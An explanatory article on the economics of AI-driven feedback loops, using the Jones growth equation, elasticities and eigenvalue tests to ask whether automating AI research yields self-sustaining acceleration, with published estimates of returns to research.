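# Competing feedback loops in AI progress, and why their net effect is hard to read early in an intelligence explosion

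## What feedback loops drive AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the research that advances AI. A better model helps engineers write code, run experiments and build the next model, which can then help more. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes one of its inputs. Several feedback loops affect AI progress at once. Some speed it up and others slow it down, and the balance between them largely determines how fast AI improves.

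The loop through research has begun to show up in measurements. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

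That finding doesn't settle what happens next. Suppose a laboratory used to need a year for an advance of a given size and now, with AI's help, needs six months. If the next advance takes four months and the one after that two and a half, progress keeps accelerating. If every later advance takes six months, the laboratory remains faster than before but stops accelerating. If the next advance takes eight months and the one after that a year, because the problems have become harder while the models add no further help, progress slows to its old pace. An observer at the end of the first six months sees the same thing in all three cases. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but it still treats a stall as possible, though unlikely.

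### What goes into a better model

Researchers, data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") contribute to AI progress. Researchers choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Data are the text, images and worked problems a model learns from, and algorithms are the methods for training and running it. Training compute is used to train a model, experimental compute is used to test research ideas before a final training run, and inference compute is used to run trained models, including those that do research.

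A company can often move chips from one use to another, so how it splits its compute is partly a choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. The paper found no public data on how much of the research budget goes to inference compute. This gap matters because AI systems that do research run on inference compute.

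Algorithmic efficiency improves when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of training compute. A year later, it has enough chips to use 400 units, and its methods are three times as efficient. The new run achieves what would have taken 400 × 3 = 1,200 units with the old methods. Training compute has risen fourfold, while effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has risen twelvefold. If the company had bought no new chips, effective training compute would still have tripled. Efficiency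 gains multiply inference compute in the same way, so a method that halves the compute needed to run a model lets the same chips run twice as many copies.

The multiplication is a simplification, because some methods help mainly at large scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small gains when it is low. Some of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency may therefore have depended on the growth in chips.

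### Loops that speed progress up

In a reinforcing loop, an increase in something leads to a further increase in the same thing. Four of them matter most for AI:

- AI improves software. Models write code, test training methods and generate training data, so the same chips yield a more capable model or more copies of an existing one. Either result adds research labour for the next round.
- AI improves chip designs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research institute in Oxford, counts here the research done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips mean more compute from the same number of factories, and so better AI to design the chips that follow.
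- AI speeds chip production. AI systems, and eventually robots, help to build and run chip factories, and the extra chips go into training better AI and better robots.
- Revenue buys compute. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates, on figures from 2025, that the leading companies' compute was growing three to four times a year and their revenue four to five times.

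These loops run at different speeds. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years, so it expects the software loop to take effect first. The loops also overlap. A company that earns more can buy compute for experiments, which helps its AI researchers find better software. Cunningham and colleagues add that economic growth generates more training data.

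Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so this kind of feedback is not unique to AI. Chan and colleagues argue that the software loop may differ in how much of the work the technology can take over. A faster chip speeds up some of the steps in designing the next chip, while people do the rest at their usual pace. As AI replaces people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process. This argument holds only to the extent that the share keeps growing.

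### Loops that slow it down

A damping loop is a chain of effects in which an increase makes further increases harder or slower. The most general one is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries early and leave the difficult ones. Economists call this the "fishing-out effect", a term Ord (2026) uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. Old discoveries can also help with new ones, but in other fields the growing difficulty has usually outweighed that help, though this isn't guaranteed in AI.

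Progress also slows when one input grows and the others do not. If AI doubles the number of promising ideas while experimental compute stays fixed, the extra ideas wait to be tested, and each further improvement to the AI researcher adds less than the last. Shortages of data, chips or human attention can limit progress in the same way. Anthropic's essay gives an example from inside the company, where human review becomes the limit on AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

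Investors and governments can also slow AI progress. Each generation of models has tended to cost more than the last, so growth depends on investors committing larger and larger sums. Competition between AI companies or weak demand could leave the companies with too little revenue to justify that investment. Governments may respond to rapid gains by restraining them. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want policymakers to consider limits on how far capabilities can rise within a given period. Such limits would restrain progress more as it sped up.

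In the economic model of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the central condition for explosive growth is that the reinforcing technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. Loops that are each too weak to do this alone may do it together.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The classic argument for runaway progress, which omits that comparison, comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". As Ord observes,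 the argument relies on repetition, with each machine building a more capable successor.

Better designers do not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each successor may be harder to design. Suppose people take a year to build a machine that does design work 10 per cent faster than they do, and that machine then designs a successor that is 10 per cent faster again. If the second step involves 5 per cent more work than the first, it takes 1.05 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.95 of a year. If the pattern continues, the eleventh machine takes about seven and a half months. If each step instead involves 20 per cent more work than the last, the second takes 1.20 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.09 years, and the eleventh machine takes nearly two and a half years. In both cases every machine is a better designer than its predecessor, as Good supposed, but progress speeds up only if the work grows more slowly than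 the designers' skill.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to make explicit the premise missing from Good's argument. His "proportionality thesis", quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If "capacity" means design skill, the thesis doesn't account for how hard the next system is to design. If it means the quality of the resulting system, the thesis assumes much of what Good needed to show.

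Good's definition implies an initial jump in progress, since a machine that far surpasses every human researcher would surely speed up research. Forethought distinguishes this jump from what follows. Progress accelerates when AI first takes over the work in a loop, but it may slow down afterwards if the loop is too weak.

Good also thought that, until machines became ultraintelligent, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working closely together. That partnership is a fair description of an AI laboratory in 2026. He expected that by about 1980 the results of such partnerships would attract large grants for further development, so his paper contains an early version of the loop from results to funding.

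### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

People usually call AI's part in improving AI "recursive self-improvement". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase in the 2000s, and people now use it to mean different things. A note by two METR researchers sorts the definitions by how much feedback they require. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the phrase to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's essay reserves it for full automation, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help.

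Ord deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is similarly broad, describing it as AI facilitating its own research and development. By definitions like these, recursive self-improvement has been under way for some time, but by Anthropic's it had not begun as of June 2026. So two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started there.

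Full automation and acceleration can also occur separately. A laboratory with no human researchers would still slow down if problems became harder faster than its AI researchers improved, and progress can accelerate before research is fully automated. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the whole research system, including its human staff. He notes that a laboratory where people check every result may pass AI's improvements on to the next model efficiently, while a highly autonomous one may waste them because its outputs fail evaluation.

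Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase for technical purposes and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The condition matters because these inputs are growing fast, and some of the observed progress comes simply from adding more of them. In the estimates they collect, staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total supply of AI chips is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

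A growth spurt is an acceleration that ends when an unimproved part of the process becomes the limit. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step to almost zero and doesn't improve the other, the total falls from 100 units towards 50 and then stops falling.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that grow to infinity in finite time, which Ord doubts anyone in the field literally expects. Chan and colleagues use it more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It is more useful to use the term in the looser sense, to mean a very fast, accelerating rise in AI capabilities driven by AI's own part in AI development.

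The beginning of such a process is harder to identify. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data that would help to detect it, but acknowledge that it is hard to define precisely. Burtsev sets an exact boundary using a "reproduction number", like the one used to tell whether an epidemic is growing. It compares the extra research productivity from an improvement in AI with the extra difficulty of further progress. When the number is above one, improvements amplify from one generation of models to the next. But in his model, a laboratory can cross that boundary before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can occur below it.

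A definition of the onset has to be less demanding if observers are to apply it. The onset is the period when AI already contributes measurably to AI research but people and outside inputs still matter. Late 2026 fits that description. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. People were more closely involved in the rest. Both a growth spurt and a self-sustaining acceleration have an onset in this sense.

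## How do several loops combine into one net effect?

To find out whether the reinforcing loops outweigh the damping ones, economists have to measure them in the same unit. Code, dollars and chips have no common unit, but changes in all of them can be measured in percentages. The elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage change in the first caused by a 1 per cent change in the second, with everything else held fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.7 per cent more discoveries a year, the elasticity is 0.7. In their framework, Cunningham and colleagues draw each quantity as a point and each influence as an arrow between two points, labelled with its elasticity. Multiplying and adding these elasticities gives the combined strength of all the loops.

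### The Jones equation

The framework starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. In a leading growth model of the early 1990s, twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this kind of prediction, and he modified the model to fit. Applied to AI, his equation is:

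speed of improvement = θ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort, and the speed of improvement is how much researchers add to A per year. The constant θ (theta) only sets the units. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) determine how progress behaves over time.

The first exponent, λ, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements a year. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many (2^0.5), because some of the newcomers run experiments that others are already running, or race them to the same result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

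The second exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. It combines the fishing-out effect with an opposite effect, in which past discoveries help later research. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) calls this opposite effect "standing on shoulders".

Past progress can help future progress even while the percentage growth rate falls. Suppose β is 0.5 and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Researchers then add about 1.4 times as much efficiency each year as before, but to a total that is twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls to about 71 per cent of its earlier value. The absolute speed of improvement falls only if β is above 1.

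The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to algorithmic efficiency. It measures the strength of the self-loop, through which existing algorithms affect the search for new ones without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Jones shows that even with a self-loop below 1, efficiency growth settles at a stable rate if the number of researchers rises steadily. Growth above that rate slows because the added difficulty outweighs the added researchers, and growth below it speeds up for the opposite reason.

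### Multiplying along a loop, adding across loops

In the original equation, people supply the research effort, and its growth comes from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability as an input to research. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, which they hold fixed at this stage. AI's contribution to research therefore forms a second loop, the AI loop.

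The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra capability raises the speed of improvement by 0.2 per cent. The AI loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If either elasticity were close to zero, the whole loop would be weak, even if the other were high.

Multiplying the elasticities also avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit. If researchers replaced their capability score with its square, the first elasticity would double to 4 and the second would halve to 0.1, but the product would still be 0.4. The strength of the loop therefore doesn't depend on the capability scale, as long as researchers use the same one for both links.

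Loops that start from the same quantity and return to it add up. If the self-loop is 0.5 and the AI loop is 0.4, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of algorithmic improvement by 0.5 per cent directly and 0.4 per cent through AI, for a total of 0.9 per cent. This sum, called the total elasticity, is the percentage rise in the speed of algorithmic improvement when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, counting every loop.

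The damping effect of harder ideas is the amount by which the self-loop falls short of 1, rather than a negative number in this sum. If the self-loop is 0.5, the AI loop has to be stronger than 0.5 to bring the total above 1.

### The three regimes

The threshold is 1 because growth rates are percentages of a rising total. When algorithmic efficiency has risen by 1 per cent, the speed of improvement also has to rise by 1 per cent just to keep the growth rate where it was. With outside inputs fixed, there are three possibilities:

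- If the total elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If it is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time.
- If it is above 1, the growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

If the AI loop strengthens from 0.4 to 0.6 while the self-loop stays at 0.5, the total elasticity rises from 0.9 to 1.1. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year in every case, the later doublings take the following times.

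| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |

The second doubling takes less than two months longer on the fizzling path than on the accelerating path, but the tenth takes three and a half times as long. If the elasticity stayed at 1.1 forever, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Some authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean this growth to infinity in finite time, though no physical process can follow the equation that far.

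A total elasticity only slightly above 1 has much less dramatic consequences. At 1.01, with the same first doubling, the infinity is about 145 years away. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make the same point about their model of the whole economy in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If the loops are only just strong enough, output can take many decades to diverge. When they assume full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere, output diverges in six years under one simple calibration. So crossing the threshold makes growth speed up rather than slow down, but how fast it speeds up depends on how far above the threshold the loops are.

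Research can also jump in speed without a rise in total elasticity. Suppose new AI tools double the speed of improvement at every level of efficiency, while total elasticity stays at 0.9. The first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months instead of 12, and the second takes 6.4 months instead of 12.9. Each doubling still takes 7 per cent longer than the one before. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of improvement has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a total elasticity above or below 1.

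Below the threshold, the loops still multiply the effect of growing outside inputs. Suppose growth in staff alone raises the speed of improvement by 2 per cent a year. With only a self-loop of 0.5, growth in algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 per cent a year. Adding an AI loop of 0.4 raises that to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 per cent. Progress would accelerate for a long time as growth rose from 4 to 20 per cent, but it would not be self-sustaining, and it would slow if the company stopped hiring.

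The multiplier grows steeply near the threshold. In Davidson and colleagues' economy-wide model, automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles long-run growth, and automating 13 per cent, spread evenly across all sectors, makes growth explosive. Both figures depend on an assumption that rules out bottlenecks, so they are better evidence of the steepness than of where the threshold lies.

### When several quantities accumulate

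A single total elasticity is enough to determine the net effect only if nothing but algorithmic efficiency accumulates. AI companies also accumulate compute, and the loops through revenue and experiments link compute and algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose the effects are as follows. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency | 1 per cent more compute |
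|---|---|---|
| Speed of algorithmic improvement | +0.6 per cent | +0.3 per cent |
| Speed at which compute is growing | +0.4 per cent | +0.5 per cent |

The four numbers form a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5). The 0.6 and 0.5 are each stock's effect on its own growth, and both are well below 1. The other two are the cross-links, or each stock's effect on the other's growth. It isn't obvious which of the four to compare with 1, or how to combine them, because the effect on growth depends on which stock has risen and by how much.

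The loops can be combined by finding a mix of increases in the two stocks that raises their speeds of growth in the same proportions. Here an equal mix works. If both stocks rise by 1 per cent, the speed of algorithmic improvement rises by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 per cent, and the speed of compute growth rises by 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 per cent. The common factor of 0.9 is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and it has the same role as total elasticity when there is only one stock. If both stocks are growing by 10 per cent a year, their speeds are rising by only about 9 per cent a year, so both growth rates are falling.

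The two-row matrix also has a second eigenvalue, 0.2, which belongs to a mix in which one stock rises while the other falls. The larger eigenvalue determines whether the two stocks can drive each other's growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* gives the general rule that growth accelerates by itself when the largest eigenvalue is above 1, however many quantities accumulate.

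If the company learns to use extra chips much more productively in research, so that 1 per cent more compute raises the speed of algorithmic improvement by 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3, the largest eigenvalue rises to about 1.04. The mix that returns in the same proportions is now 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency with 0.74 per cent more compute, which raises the two speeds by about 1.04 and 0.77 per cent. Neither stock speeds up its own growth any more than before, but the loops that were too weak alone can now accelerate together because the link between them is stronger.

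Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the test for two stocks that needs no eigenvalues. Each stock's shortfall is the amount by which its effect on itself falls below 1. Growth accelerates if the product of the two cross-links is larger than the product of the two shortfalls. In the example, the shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.5, so their product is 0.20. The original cross-links give 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is too small, while the strengthened ones give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is enough.

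They apply this test to two kinds of algorithmic efficiency, one for training models and one for running them. A more capable model finds ways to run models with less compute. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, who improve the training methods and produce an even more capable model. This loop passes through both kinds of efficiency and can push the system over the threshold when the training loop alone would not. They also extend the framework to loops through revenue and investment, which adds five more elasticities to estimate.

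When there are several stocks, one of them can accelerate for a while even though the system as a whole is below the threshold. The first matrix, with its eigenvalue of 0.9, is an example. If compute is growing by 30 per cent a year and algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent, the speed of algorithmic improvement rises by 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 15 per cent a year. That is faster than efficiency itself is growing, so algorithmic progress accelerates. The speed of compute growth rises by only 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 19 per cent a year, which is less than 30, so compute growth slows. As it slows, it speeds up algorithmic improvement less, and algorithmic progress eventually slows too. Someone who measured only the algorithms would see the acceleration and could easily think it would last.

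### Adding up returns to research

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a simpler test, which is whether the returns to research, r, are above 1. Here r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the Jones equation, r equals λ ÷ β. Suppose AI does all the research, and its effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency because the same chips can run more copies. The AI loop then has a strength of λ and the self-loop a strength of 1 − β. These add up to more than 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

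Forethought also uses r for the loops through chip technology and chip production, and adds the values together. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates. This rule agrees with the eigenvalue test when the loops all feed a shared pool of AI researchers.

In one example, a software loop and a chip technology loop each have a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.5, so each has an r of 0.6. Alone, each has a total elasticity of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and would fizzle out. Together, each also raises the other's speed by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent of progress, because both enlarge the pool of researchers. The matrix has rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.1. The r values add up to 1.2. The largest eigenvalue and the sum of the r values differ in size, but in this set-up they are always on the same side of 1.

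Forethought guesses that the software loop alone has about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration after full automation, if people do nothing to hold it back. Adding the chip technology loop raises this to about 75 per cent, and adding chip production as well raises it to about 90 per cent. These figures are judgements rather than outputs of a model. The strengths of the loops are also correlated, because all three would be weak if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. Adding loops therefore reduces the risk of a stall by less than it would if their strengths were independent.

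### Why today's regime need not last

All these tests describe a system at one moment, but progress can change the elasticities they use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, algorithmic efficiency or training compute. Suppose training compute stays at 100 units. Raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. The elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency has fallen from 1 to zero, which eliminates the AI loop. A system with a self-loop of 0.5 and an AI loop of 0.6 would drop from a total elasticity of 1.1 to 0.5 until someone bought more training compute.

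Real algorithms are less extreme, but many past gains did depend on scale, perhaps partly because of what researchers chose to look for. While training compute was growing quickly, they had good reason to look for methods that worked well in large training runs. They had little reason to look for methods too demanding for their chips, and little means of testing them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers or AI systems might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The AI loop could then continue without more chips.

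Elasticities can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In their tentative calibration, the loops are below the threshold but getting stronger. They expect some accelerations to turn out to be temporary growth spurts. Forethought expects even a strong loop to weaken eventually as technology approaches physical limits, so accelerating growth would be only the early part of an S-shaped curve.

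Cross-links can also weaken on their own. If better methods for running models stopped helping research on training, progress in running models could keep accelerating while progress in training did not. A company would then run its models ever more cheaply, but the models would improve at an ordinary pace.

### What the framework assumes and leaves out

The tests above concern algorithmic efficiency, which can accelerate without a matching acceleration in what models can do. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities, which are all that the research loop needs, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1, so that each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.1 per cent. If the same rise also reduces the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency by 0.2 per cent, the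 growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1 per cent. AI research would accelerate while progress in most other kinds of work slowed down.

The most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress, according to a note for METR (2026) by two of the paper's authors. Too little is known about how human and AI researchers differ to specify exactly how people, AI systems and experimental compute combine to produce discoveries, so the paper uses only the elasticity, which researchers may be able to measure directly. This is an advantage of the framework, but a measured elasticity applies to the conditions in which someone measured it and is a poor guide to what happens after ten more doublings.

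The paper makes a stronger assumption in order to use historical data in the condition. It combines people, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort, and assumes that this effort faces the same growing difficulty whatever its mix. The past returns to research by mostly human teams then also apply to research by AI.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to doubt this. When research effort grew slowly, laboratories had time to work out how to divide the work, so progress was usually limited more by a lack of researchers than by the difficulty of dividing the work among them. If automation multiplied research effort very quickly, laboratories might not be able to divide the work fast enough. An exponent λ estimated from history would then be too high for the period of rapid automation, which is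 the period people most want to forecast.

The historical estimates are also unreliable. Analysts usually infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from the growth in capability that training compute does not explain, so any error in the compute figures becomes an error in the efficiency estimate. Research effort is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that a count of researchers in one field misses ideas from neighbouring fields and growth in the computing power available for experiments. They find that in many practical cases the data cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured effort had no effect on progress. That is implausible, so poor measurement is the more likely explanation.

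Davidson and colleagues simplify differently when calculating their 13 per cent threshold. They assume that plentiful AI work on some tasks can always compensate for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. If it can't, adding AI workers brings smaller and smaller gains, and the growth they cause trails off. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

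Cunningham and colleagues list several things they have yet to model, including research taste (the judgement about which problems are worth pursuing) and a laboratory's decision about which tasks to automate. Their equations also contain no delays. In the equations, a better algorithm raises capability immediately, but a real company has to train a new model before it can use that model to help develop the next one.

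## Does AI research pay for itself as ideas get harder to find?

The software loop is easiest to see at a company where AI does all the research and compute is fixed. Each discovery lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but the remaining problems are harder. Research sustains its own progress if the gain in research effort at least matches the added difficulty. The returns to research, r, measure that gain relative to the added difficulty.

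### What r measures

In the Jones equation, the time it takes to double algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to A^β ÷ L^λ, where L is research effort. If research effort stays the same, each doubling of A makes the next one take 2^β times as long. To keep the doubling time constant, L^λ must also grow by a factor of 2^β, so L must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). This equals 2^(1/r), since r = λ ÷ β.

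A company that relies on people has to hire more of them to get the extra effort. A company that relies on AI gets it from the discovery itself, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model once it runs twice as efficiently. If r is above 1, 2^(1/r) is less than 2, so twice the effort is more than the company needs and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, twice the effort is too little and progress slows.

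Suppose the chips can run 100 AI researchers at first, the first doubling of efficiency takes 600 researcher-months, and the researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). Three doublings then go as follows.

| | AI researchers | Work needed if r = 0.8 | Time taken | Work needed if r = 1.2 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 100 | 600 | 6.0 months | 600 | 6.0 months |
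| Second doubling | 200 | 1,427 | 7.1 months | 1,069 | 5.3 months |
| Third doubling | 400 | 3,394 | 8.5 months | 1,905 | 4.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Even when r is 1.2, the third doubling takes more than three times as much work as the first. But by then there are four times as many researchers, so it takes less time.

r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on how much research effort is duplicated. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes about 6 per cent less time than the last, instead of 11 per cent less.

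Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case where AI has just taken over all the research and the sheer number of AI researchers has cut the first doubling to one month. With an r of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days.

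### Estimating r from two growth rates

No laboratory has yet handed all its research to AI, so the estimates of r come from periods when people did nearly all of it. If algorithmic efficiency grew at a steady rate during such a period, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the Jones equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

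The growth rates in this division have to be in doublings (or logarithms). If efficiency triples each year while the research staff grows 2.3-fold, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year and the staff about 1.2 times, so r is about 1.6/1.2, or 1.3.

Erdil and colleagues consider this shortcut good enough for rough calculations. It works well when research effort has risen steadily and λ is fairly large, but it can give misleading results when λ is small. Estimating λ and β separately requires at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, but researchers usually have only an average growth rate for language models.

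The answer also depends on which growth rates are used. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to 3.5-fold, for the full set of methods. Their range for staff growth is twofold to threefold a year. Combining the slowest efficiency growth with the fastest staff growth gives an r of about 0.4, while combining the fastest efficiency growth with the slowest staff growth gives 1.8.

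### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess in 2024. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated it for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Eth and Davidson combined results from several fields, and Forethought reports an estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025).

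| Source | Subject | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, compute growing | none | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, compute fixed | none | 0.5 to 2 |

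The ranges are not comparable, because those for chess, image recognition and language models are statistical intervals, while Eth and Davidson's are judgements. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues assume that r stays within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 1.2 to 1.9, after full automation, and that nothing else limits progress. Under those assumptions, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

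Chess has the best record of results and the lowest estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Because each version has a measured playing strength, they could track how much less computing each new version needed to play equally well. Research effort is much harder to define. They could count the people working on leading chess programs or everyone working on programs that play games, and in a young field the smaller group tends to grow much faster. Stockfish's biggest jump came in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, a method from outside chess. Eth and Davidson consider chess less relevant to today's AI than image recognition.

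For image recognition and language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers. This count misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency in each field, so they had to assume a constant rate of progress, although they think reasoning models may have sped it up. Some earlier fits put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ho and Whitfill consider that unrealistic, but they hope that r is more reliable than the two exponents used to calculate it.

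They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. The growth rates of these two inputs imply an r of about 0.96, because spending on compute grew faster than staff. This measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI draws on and which probably grew more slowly. Including it would raise r. They also warn that fixed experimental compute could cut all their estimates to about a third of their current values, putting them all below 1.

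Eth and Davidson cite central estimates for r of 1.1 in linear programming, 1.6 in reinforcement learning and 3.5 in programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, they get an r of about 4 by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth in research effort of about 7 per cent a year. They infer the 7 per cent from the numbers of American programming jobs and computer science degrees between 1970 and 2014. Most people with those jobs or degrees were not inventing algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

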